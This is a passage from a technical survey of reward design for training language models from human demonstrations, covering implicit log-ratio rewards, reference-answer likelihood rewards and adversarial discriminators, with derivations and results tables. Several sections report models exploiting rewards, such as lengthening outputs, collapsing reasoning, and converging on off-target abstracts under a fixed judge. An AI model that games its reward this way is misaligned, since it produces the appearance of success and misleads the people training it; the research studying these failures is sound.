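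Length was a problem here, as the KL argument predicts. When Zhang and colleagues gave the log-ratio as a reward at each token, nearly every token earned a non-negative reward and the outputs kept getting longer. Giving the whole sum at the end stopped this. But their training did not discount later rewards, so a long output still earned the same total, and some incentive to write more probably remained. In another experiment, they added 9,000 answers written by GPT-4 to the SFT data. Self-Rewarding PPO then raised Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate from 16.2% to 21.2%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 22.6% to 21.7%. LLaMA3 showed the same pattern.

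Hao and colleagues faced a different kind of instability in 2022. They trained a small model on 60,000 exchanges from human dialogues, then used their reward to train it further on a million film subtitles without replies. BLEU for two-word overlap rose from 8.96 to 11.02, compared with 9.10 for training on the model's own replies. But when they sampled from the current policy at every step, training collapsed into meaningless sentences, so they sampled from a copy that they updated only every 5,000 steps.

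### A guarantee that assumes coverage

Li, Vu and colleagues give a condition under which a higher learned reward means a higher true reward. If training raises the expected learned return by $m$, the true return rises by at least

$$m-2H\max_{s,a}\big|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big|$$

The factor $2H$ allows for the worst case, in which the old and new policies each generate up to $H$ tokens and have none in common. The maximum covers every state and every token, including continuations of prefixes that no person would write.

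Suppose outputs have 300 tokens and training raises the learned return by 30, or 0.1 per token. The guarantee is positive only if the largest error is below $30/600=0.05$, so every probability ratio must be accurate to within about 5%. If the ratio for one token after one strange prefix is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the error is 6.9 and the guarantee becomes $30-4{,}140=-4{,}110$, which rules out only a fall of more than 4,110 in the true return.

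Unlike the earlier coverage bounds, this one does not require knowing how often the new policy writes each output, but only because it assumes that the reward is accurate on all of them. Li, Xu and colleagues' theory has the same weakness. One of their theorems gives a bound of $H\epsilon/2$ on how much the learned reward can distort a comparison between two answers, a quantity that can never exceed 1. For 300 tokens, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0067, so the model's probability for every token in every state would have to be within 0.7% of the human one.

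Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the reward's error is at most proportional to the difference between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's. The proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward. Their equivalence with SFT holds only without an extra penalty, so the proof does not establish that the reward from an ordinary SFT model is accurate.

In practice, the policy may never reach the outputs where the errors are large. It starts from the SFT model, and Self-Rewarding PPO uses a substantial KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.5. The weight in Dense-Path REINFORCE is only 0.00001, so that method relies mostly on small updates and limited training to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

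### The trouble with paraphrases

Errors can also appear close to the training data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model built from the same language models with the same data and loss. An implicit reward model scores an answer by the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. An explicit one adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a single number.

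In a simple test, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had come to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

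This happens because tokens compete for probability. Suppose the training example begins with "Yes", but "Sure" would work as well. Raising the probability of "Yes" lowers that of its closest alternatives, including "Sure", so a good paraphrase can lose reward because the original gained it. In an explicit reward model, answers don't compete this way, and those with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations, so their rewards rise together.

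Razin and colleagues then trained six models on larger sets of preferences. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
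| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Leaving out the reference model did not explain the gap, so the subtraction is neither its cause nor its cure.

There are some good replies in defense of the SFT-based rewards. All these models learned from preference pairs, and that training also lowers the probability of the rejected answers, which SFT does not do. Four handwritten answers are a poor substitute for 100,000 varied demonstrations, in which some answers begin with "Yes" and others with "Sure". The implicit models also did better than the explicit ones when they moved from chat to mathematics and code, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' success with prompts from a new dataset.

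A reward used for training also mostly scores text from a policy that started as the SFT model, so the wording should be familiar. This is a narrower task than ranking arbitrary answers. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can judge outputs it cannot generate, since theirs recognised valid round trips through a network of points 99.3% of the time but never produced one.

The first reply is only partly convincing. Tokens compete for probability whenever training makes a chosen answer more likely, and SFT does this with every demonstration. No experiment here measures SFT-based log-ratios on paraphrases of human demonstrations, so the size of the problem is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward transfers less well to new prompts if the pretrained model is weak or SFT has overfitted. They found it more robust when the SFT data included some of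 the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

The reward can also be wrong about outputs whose wording is familiar to the model. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify biases and false beliefs it has already learned. To avoid scoring the model's own answers, the reward can be based only on how probable a human-written answer is after each piece of reasoning the model generates.

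## Can the model explore its reasoning while the reward stays on the human answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Training can let the model generate its own reasoning and take only the final answer, called the reference answer, from a human demonstration. The training program puts the reference answer after the model's reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer.

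Suppose a question asks how many apples are left and the reference answer is "6". The model gives "6" a probability of 0.8 after reasoning correctly, but only 0.02 after reasoning that contains a subtraction error. Training rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable, so the correct reasoning becomes more likely and the flawed reasoning less likely, without anyone having to check an answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such rewards can still depend on people, who may have written the reference answers.

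A reward for the likelihood of the model's own output can favour an empty output or an endlessly repeated phrase. The model can't exploit that here, because the scored answer comes from the human demonstration. On new questions, reasoning can raise the average log-probability of human answers only by making them easier to predict, but on questions that recur in training, the model can also memorise the answers. Coverage still matters, because the model has to assign sensible probabilities to answers after reasoning that no person wrote.

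### The two parts of the gradient

Let $z$ be the reasoning and $y^*$ the reference answer. With log-probability as the reward, the quantity to maximise for a prompt is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two terms. The policy-gradient identity turns the result back into an average over sampled reasoning:

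$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;+\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\Big]$$

The first term is a policy gradient that reinforces the reasoning. The second is the SFT gradient for the reference answer, except that the answer follows the model's own reasoning. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that without any reasoning the method reduces to SFT.

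In practice, each sample's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. In the apple example, the rewards are the log-probabilities −0.22 and −3.91, so the two pieces of reasoning get weights of +3.69 and −3.69.

The SFT term has a weight of 1 after both. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, object to this. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples, the SFT term still pushes the model to answer "6", which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Their method, VeriFree, uses the probability itself as the reward:

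$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The SFT term now has a weight of 0.8 after the correct reasoning and 0.02 after the flawed reasoning. GOLD-δ and DFT weight individual tokens in a similar way, while VeriFree weights the whole answer.

VeriFree's reward is also the probability that an answer sampled from the model would match the reference exactly. Its gradient therefore has the same average as the gradient from a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, but it is less noisy. After the flawed reasoning, an exact-match reward would be 0 about 49 times out of 50, while VeriFree computes the average, 0.02, without sampling an answer.

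### Five ways to turn the probability into a reward

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ |
| VeriFree | $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$ |
| JEPO | $\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_i)$, for a group of $n$ samples |
| RLPR | $\frac{1}{\lvert y^*\rvert}\sum_t\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$, minus the same average without reasoning |
| NOVER | rank by $\exp\!\big(-\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\,/\,(\lvert y^*\rvert\,N)\big)$, lowest value first |

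Rewarding log-probability instead of probability gives more weight to improvements on unlikely answers. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to VeriFree's reward, but adds 2.3 to the log-probability. When people give different answers to the same question, the log-probability reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as people do, as with SFT. The plain probability reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, as with GOLD-δ.

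JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, averages the reference answer's probability over several reasoning attempts before taking the logarithm. Suppose the reference answer has probabilities of 0.8, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 after four attempts. With plain log-probability, the first attempt gets a weight of +4.4 and each of the others gets −1.5. With JEPO, the weights are +3.0 and −0.3, so it penalizes a bad attempt only slightly if another attempt at the same question succeeds.

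In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, which they think reacts too strongly to small differences such as synonyms. In their example, an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the mean only goes from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score the answer gets without any reasoning, and count negative results as zero. RLPR has no SFT term. It applies the reward to both the reasoning and the answer the model wrote itself, so a wrong answer that follows good reasoning can become more likely.

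Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions and answers from the web, filtered with help from language models. Its average accuracy on seven tests rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy reached 52.6% with a reward from hand-written checking rules, 52.0% with a trained verifier model and 49.4% with VeriFree.

*NOVER* (2025) computes the answer's perplexity with a slowly updated copy of the model and bases the reward only on how that perplexity ranks among the samples for a prompt. It first divides the answer's average log-probability per token by $N = 1+\log\lvert z\rvert$, where $\lvert z\rvert$ is the number of reasoning tokens. This correction favours long reasoning. If the average log-probability is −1, the adjusted perplexity is 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. A second reward counters this by favouring samples that have both lower perplexity and fewer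 tokens than others. The training examples included human translations of books and material written with help from language models. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% across seven test sets, compared with 38.9% for SFT on the same examples.

### What happens when the answer is long

Suppose the reference answer has 200 tokens. The model gives each token a probability of 0.90 after one piece of reasoning and 0.91 after a slightly better one.

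| Reward | 0.90 per token | 0.91 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000064 |
| Log-probability | −21.1 | −18.9 |
| Mean token probability | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The probability is about 7 in 10 billion in the first case. The better reasoning makes the answer nine times as likely, but the two rewards differ by only about 6 in a billion, so the model learns almost nothing. The log-probabilities differ by 2.2, which is large enough to learn from. Dividing the rewards by their spread within a group would magnify the tiny differences, but the sample with the highest probability would then often get nearly all the credit.

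### Meta's comparison

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta compared most of these rewards under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained two small models that could already follow instructions, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 mathematics problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof and Alpaca have long answers and about 50,000 examples each. NuminaProof contains proofs from competitions and online forums, mostly written by people, and Alpaca contains answers to general instructions, written by another model.

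The baselines were SFT on the answers without reasoning and, for the short answers, reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward. The table shows accuracy (%) on short answers when the model always picks its most probable token.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| SFT without reasoning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
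| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

All four kinds of reward did about equally well. The likelihood rewards were slightly ahead of exact match in most cases, and they don't require sampling an answer.

The differences were larger when the models sampled their answers. Llama's accuracy on MATH was then 41.4% with the probability reward and 34.7% with log-probability. Log-probability had the lowest perplexity, at 2.2, compared with 2.6 for SFT, 7.1 for probability and 13.9 for exact match. These results fit the difference between the two rewards' best policies, because a model trained on log-probability keeps some probability on every plausible answer and so sometimes samples a wrong one.

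The next table gives perplexity on unseen long reference answers (lower is better), with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The count includes formatting tokens, which make up all five tokens for SFT.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| SFT without reasoning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
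| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |

Rewarding plain probability produced no progress on proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well everywhere. On long answers, however, the model trained with it only matched SFT, and did so by dropping nearly all its reasoning. With almost no reasoning left to reinforce, training consists of little more than the SFT term.

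Perplexity on reference answers is also close to what SFT and the log-probability reward optimise directly. The study did not rate the proofs or replies the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether they were equally good.

### Why the reasoning shrinks

Kwiatkowski and colleagues had an untrained Llama model write 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems per dataset. For a given problem, the reference answer tended to have a higher log-probability after shorter reasoning, for both MATH and the proofs. The model even assigned a proof a higher log-probability straight after the question than after its own reasoning. The log-probability reward therefore favoured shorter reasoning from the start. During training, the reasoning got shorter at first, then recovered its length on mathematics problems with short answers but not on problems with long answers.

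The logarithm may partly explain why reasoning collapsed. Suppose half of people would answer one way and half another. A model that answers without reasoning can give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a log-probability of −0.69. If its reasoning first commits to one of the two at random and raises that answer to 0.9, the reference answer gets 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, for an average log-probability of −1.20. The reasoning lowers the reward, even though either answer would be fine. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, so VeriFree's reward doesn't penalize the reasoning. The logarithm can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also collapsed when the reward was the mean token probability.

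A long reference answer may also leave little for the reasoning to add. The model predicts each line of a proof after reading the human lines before it, and those lines may guide it better than its own plan. Kwiatkowski and colleagues make the related suggestion that a model can do hidden reasoning in its internal layers over a long answer.

As remedies, they tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less likely. They also tried training the model, before reinforcement learning, to predict reference answers after its own reasoning. The reasoning length then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched SFT.

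Tang and colleagues got a better result with JEPO. After training, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave unseen reference proofs from the same collection a higher likelihood than they did after SFT. Training lasted about ten times as long as in the Meta study, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the benefit of reasoning may take much longer to appear. On proofs, progress stalled at a worse level without the SFT term, while on MATH a small weight on that term worked better. They suggest that reasoning about a short problem nearly determines the answer, while reasoning about a proof gives only an outline, and the model still has to learn to write the proof.

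Reasoning can also collapse under other rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes models that began guessing with very little reasoning after about 70 training steps. When given a bonus for length, they wrote nonsense until they ran out of space. With a bonus for reaching a target length, they wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The paper concludes that a length bonus should depend on the final answer being correct, which again requires a way to check the answer.

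### Long reasoning and vague credit

Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* that, with short answers, the reference answer's probability can become less useful for telling good reasoning from bad as the reasoning gets longer. On two sets of difficult questions, the rewards for reasoning that ended in correct and in incorrect answers moved closer together with length. Rewards for the same question also varied less, and training depends on those differences. Harder questions also tend to produce longer reasoning, so length may not be the only cause.

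Kao and colleagues responded by choosing more questions on which the model was already fairly certain of its direct answer. They also penalised length, but only where all the samples for a question were long and had similar rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 58.0% with their method, up from 56.2% with RLPR, when trained on the same 77,000 web questions. After 320 steps it had generated 62% fewer tokens. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the difficult science questions, fell from 43.4% to 40.7%, possibly because the new method favours easier questions and shorter reasoning.

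A single reward for the whole chain of thought also doesn't show which steps helped. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) give more credit to tokens that become more likely when the prompt contains the reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH and a partly model-written set of general questions. A log-probability reward alone gave the same average accuracy as a right-or-wrong reward in mathematics and science (31.5%), but raised the general-knowledge average from 34.6% to 36.4%. Adding credit for individual tokens raised the averages to 34.0% and 37.0%. However, tokens that become more likely given the answer aren't necessarily the ones that helped find it.

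*OPERA* (2026) rewards passages in which the model reconsiders its work if they raise the log-probability of a reference response. It identifies these passages by set keywords. The reward depends on whether a passage helped but not on how much, and each further passage earns less. Both rules are meant to stop the model from collecting reward through small fluctuations or by reconsidering endlessly.

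### Correct answers in other words, and correct answers for bad reasons

All the rewards described so far depend on the wording of the reference. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and a sound calculation leads the model to write "1.6" with a probability of 0.95 and "8/5" with a probability of 0.03. VeriFree gives this reasoning a reward of 0.03. Muddled reasoning that leads the model to write "8/5" or "7/5" with equal probability gets 0.5. One could add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them takes a lot of work, if it is possible at all. The problem is larger for a valid proof that takes a different route from the reference.

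Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), from Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, does consider the answer the model wrote. It measures how probable the reference is after reasoning that tends to lead to that answer. For a generated answer $a$ and $M$ sampled pieces of reasoning, the estimate is

$$R(a)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}$$

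In one of their examples, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". The table gives made-up probabilities after each of three pieces of reasoning.

| Answer | First | Second | Third | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

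The paraphrase scores almost as well as "No", because the same reasoning leads to both. On average, CER equals an exact-match reward, but it spreads credit over related answers. Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions from the web, and CER outperformed exact match, VeriFree and a trained verifier model on average.

But CER measures which answers occur together, and wrong answers can occur together with right ones. In a counting problem whose answer is 14, the answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues interpret the score for 13 as credit for being close, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. The answer 13 got that score because the reasoning that led to it also left 14 fairly likely. If the model gave "Yes" and "No" equal probability after every piece of reasoning, CER would give both answers 0.5.

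None of these rewards checks whether the reasoning is valid. Reasoning with two mistakes that cancel out to give "6 apples" can get as high a reward as a correct calculation. A program that checks only the final answer has the same weakness, but likelihood rewards can also be high for reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely without arriving at it. For tasks such as letters and stories, where a good answer may share few words with the reference, a discriminator can score the model's own answer instead.

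## Can a reward be learned by contrasting demonstrations with the model's own outputs?

Demonstrations contain no examples of bad outputs that a reward function should score low, but the model's own outputs can provide them. If a model often produces something that people rarely write, that suggests a fault, even if nobody has rated the output.

This contrast follows from the maximum-likelihood objective of maximum-entropy IRL, which Zeng and colleagues give in a version with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the gradient of this objective for a reward $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$:

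$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{human}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

The first term raises the reward of the human demonstrations, and the second lowers the reward of the policy's outputs. Sampling from the policy gives an estimate of the second term, so there is no need to sum scores over all possible outputs.

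In the sky example, the net push on an ending's reward is its frequency in human text minus its frequency in the wide model's outputs. This is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 for "blue" and 0.01 − 0.20 = −0.19 for "loud". Neither people nor the model write the string "%%zq", so it gets no push and its reward still depends on how the network generalises.

### The best possible discriminator

A discriminator is a classifier that reads an output and estimates the probability $D$ that it is a demonstration and not one of the model's own outputs. Training uses equal numbers of both and maximises

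$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{human}}}\big[\log D(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{model}}}\big[\log(1-D(y))\big]$$

A single output contributes $p_{\text{human}}\log D+p_{\text{model}}\log(1-D)$. The derivative with respect to $D$ is zero when $p_{\text{human}}/D=p_{\text{model}}/(1-D)$, which gives the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

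For "blue" this is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60, and for "loud" it is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) = 0.05.

The discriminator's score for an output depends only on how likely people are to produce it relative to the model. This avoids a weakness of human likelihood, which ranked an empty page above every good sentence in an earlier example. The discriminator gives both the empty page and a good sentence 0.5 if the model produces each as often as people do. If people leave one page in 10,000 empty and the model starts leaving half its pages empty, the empty page's score drops to 0.0002.

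Rare good answers also score better. If one person in a million would prove a theorem and the model does so once in a billion attempts, a perfect discriminator gives the proof a score of 0.999. That advantage disappears once the model proves the theorem as often as people do, so the discriminator never pushes the model to be right more often than its demonstrators.

### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

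Suppose training freezes the discriminator and uses $D$ as the reward. "Blue" has the highest score, so the best policy always writes "blue". A discriminator retrained on the new outputs would lower the score for "blue" to 0.6/1.6 = 0.38 and raise the scores for the other human endings to nearly 1, because the model no longer writes them. This would push the model back towards variety. The push stops only when the model matches human writing and every ending scores 0.5.

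Retraining the discriminator also corrects high scores for gibberish. A frozen discriminator might give "%%zq" a score of 0.9, and reinforcement learning could exploit this error. With retraining, the string becomes a negative example once the model writes it, and its score falls towards zero.

The discriminator's training data cover the current policy's outputs because half of the data come from that policy, $\pi$. Their distribution is $d=\tfrac12(p_{\text{human}}+\pi)$, which is never less than $\tfrac12\pi$, so the coverage coefficient is at most 2. With demonstrations alone, it would be infinite for a policy that always writes "%%zq". Because the coefficient is at most 2, the discriminator's average error on the policy's outputs is at most twice its average error on its own training data. This bound holds only until the next policy update, and it applies to errors in distinguishing human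 outputs from the policy's, not to errors in judging quality.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) compared a fixed judge with a retrained one. The demonstrations were 5,000 abstracts of biomedical papers, but the model was prompted only for a plausible research abstract, with no field named. The fixed judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had a real abstract to compare with each generated one and had information that the real ones were biomedical. The reward it gave kept rising, but at the final checkpoint 125 of 128 outputs were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, a topic outside the target field. With a retrained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell slightly and then recovered.

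The two judges also used different models, prompts and kinds of reward, so retraining may not explain the whole difference. Still, a judge retrained on a few batches of oyster abstracts would easily have recognised new ones.

### Which number to use as the reward

Researchers have used $D$ itself, its logarithm and its log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, as rewards. The table gives all three for a perfect discriminator.

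| Output | Human probability ÷ model probability | $D$ | $\log D$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare proof | 1,000 | 0.999 | −0.001 | +6.9 |
| "Blue" | 1.5 | 0.60 | −0.51 | +0.41 |
| "Loud" | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Gibberish | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −13.8 | −13.8 |

The log-odds equal $\log p_{\text{human}}-\log p_{\text{model}}$, and their average over the model's outputs is the negative reverse KL. A discriminator can estimate the ratio $p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{model}}$ from samples, although Huszár had thought nobody could train on the reverse KL directly.

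Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, worked out what $D$ corresponds to. With a perfect discriminator, its average over the model's outputs is

$$\frac12-\frac14\sum_y\frac{\big(p_{\text{human}}(y)-p_{\text{model}}(y)\big)^2}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions match and never more than 2. All three rewards rank the same model first among the four models of the sky sentence, but they do not all rank the others in the same order.

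| Model | Average $D$ | Average $\log D$ | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Wide (20% "loud") | 0.44 | −1.11 | −0.46 |
| Narrow (97% "blue") | 0.39 | −0.94 | −0.41 |
| Always "blue" | 0.38 | −0.98 | −0.51 |

$D$ ranks the wide model above the narrow one because an output that people almost never write can lose at most one point. The logarithms penalise "loud" much more heavily.

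Damani and colleagues recommend $D$ because it stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds can take extreme values, and a few extreme rewards make policy-gradient estimates noisy. But $D$ barely distinguishes a bad output from a terrible one, so it gives a weak model little direction.

The result about divergences also assumes that the discriminator is always perfect, whereas each policy update treats it as fixed. Treating it as fixed doesn't change the direction of the update when the reward is the log-odds, but it does when the reward is $D$, because the derivative of $p_{\text{human}}p_{\text{model}}/(p_{\text{human}}+p_{\text{model}})$ with respect to $p_{\text{model}}$ is $D^2$. An update that followed the Le Cam divergence exactly would therefore weight outputs by $D^2$, not $D$. Both weights rank outputs the same way, and neither changes the model once it matches human writing.

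If each token gets its own reward, the reward's sign also affects output length. $\log D$ is never positive, so it favours short outputs, while $D$ is never negative, so it favours long ones. *TAD* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites earlier work on this kind of reward bias. Giving one reward for the whole output avoids the problem.

### From simulated robots to language models

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014 mainly for images, train a generator against a discriminator. In 2016, Ho and Ermon applied this approach to demonstrations with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which they tested on simulated robots. The discriminator compares pairs of states and actions, as *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) explains, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce pairs that look like the expert's.

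Text GANs followed, but many did worse than ordinary SFT. An image generator can receive gradients directly from the discriminator, but a text generator chooses discrete tokens, so it has to rely on noisy policy gradients. Caccia and colleagues reported in 2018 that SFT models sampled at a suitable temperature beat text GANs on both quality and variety. TextGAIL (2021) used larger pretrained models and also trained the generator on the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues note that doing this with a modern reasoning model would require written-out expert reasoning.

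Sun and van der Schaar returned to the idea in *Inverse-RLignment*, where they trained a classifier from demonstrations and used it to choose the best of several outputs. The classifier stayed fixed, so best-of-$n$ sampling limited the effect of its mistakes. Joint reward and policy learning instead alternates between raising the reward of demonstrations relative to the policy's current outputs and improving the policy on that reward.

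Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, does this without a separate discriminator. Let $y$ be a demonstration and $y'$ an output from the previous version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. SPIN minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The loss falls when the demonstration gains more probability than the model's own answer. After each round, the new model produces the next set of negatives. ChatGPT, not people, wrote the demonstrations in SPIN's main experiments. Its reward is a log-ratio of the kind that Razin and colleagues found unreliable on paraphrases, although fresh negatives in each round may correct some of the errors.

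### Comparing two answers at a time

In Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a method from Cai and colleagues, a single language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it reasons about two unlabelled answers to the same question, one from the policy and one from a demonstration, and picks the one it judges to be the demonstration. The critic gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly, and the policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic chooses the policy's answer instead.

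The critic can also declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 it could expect from guessing, and gave the policy 0.6. The tie option matters most when the policy is nearly as good as its demonstrators, because a critic forced to guess would give random rewards.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of demonstration. GPT-5 wrote the solutions for Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath supplied about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, they used about 40,000 poems by people, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath, and for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

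| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood of the demonstrated answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Exact check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO did better than every method that lacked an exact check, but it scored 8.7 points below training with the exact check on DeepMath. The likelihood rewards from the previous section failed on Countdown and barely helped with poems, since a plan rarely makes a poem predictable. A critic can instead assess the poem the model wrote. RARO's poems still lost three out of four comparisons, and the only judge was another language model.

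When a problem has one correct answer, a critic that compares two answers is partly an answer checker. It can do no better than declare a tie when the answers agree, and it has to identify the correct one when they differ.

Cai and colleagues also tested a simpler method, closely related to SPIN, that trained for three rounds on pairs favouring demonstrations over freshly sampled answers. Accuracy on Countdown was 40.4% after the first round, about the same as SFT, but fell to 32.2% after the third, so fresh negatives were not enough to make the method work on that task.

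### Labelling reasoning by its final answer

When the demonstrations include reasoning, a discriminator can score the reasoning too. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which uses the discriminator's log-odds as the reward, averages them over the tokens, and trains the policy only on its own outputs.

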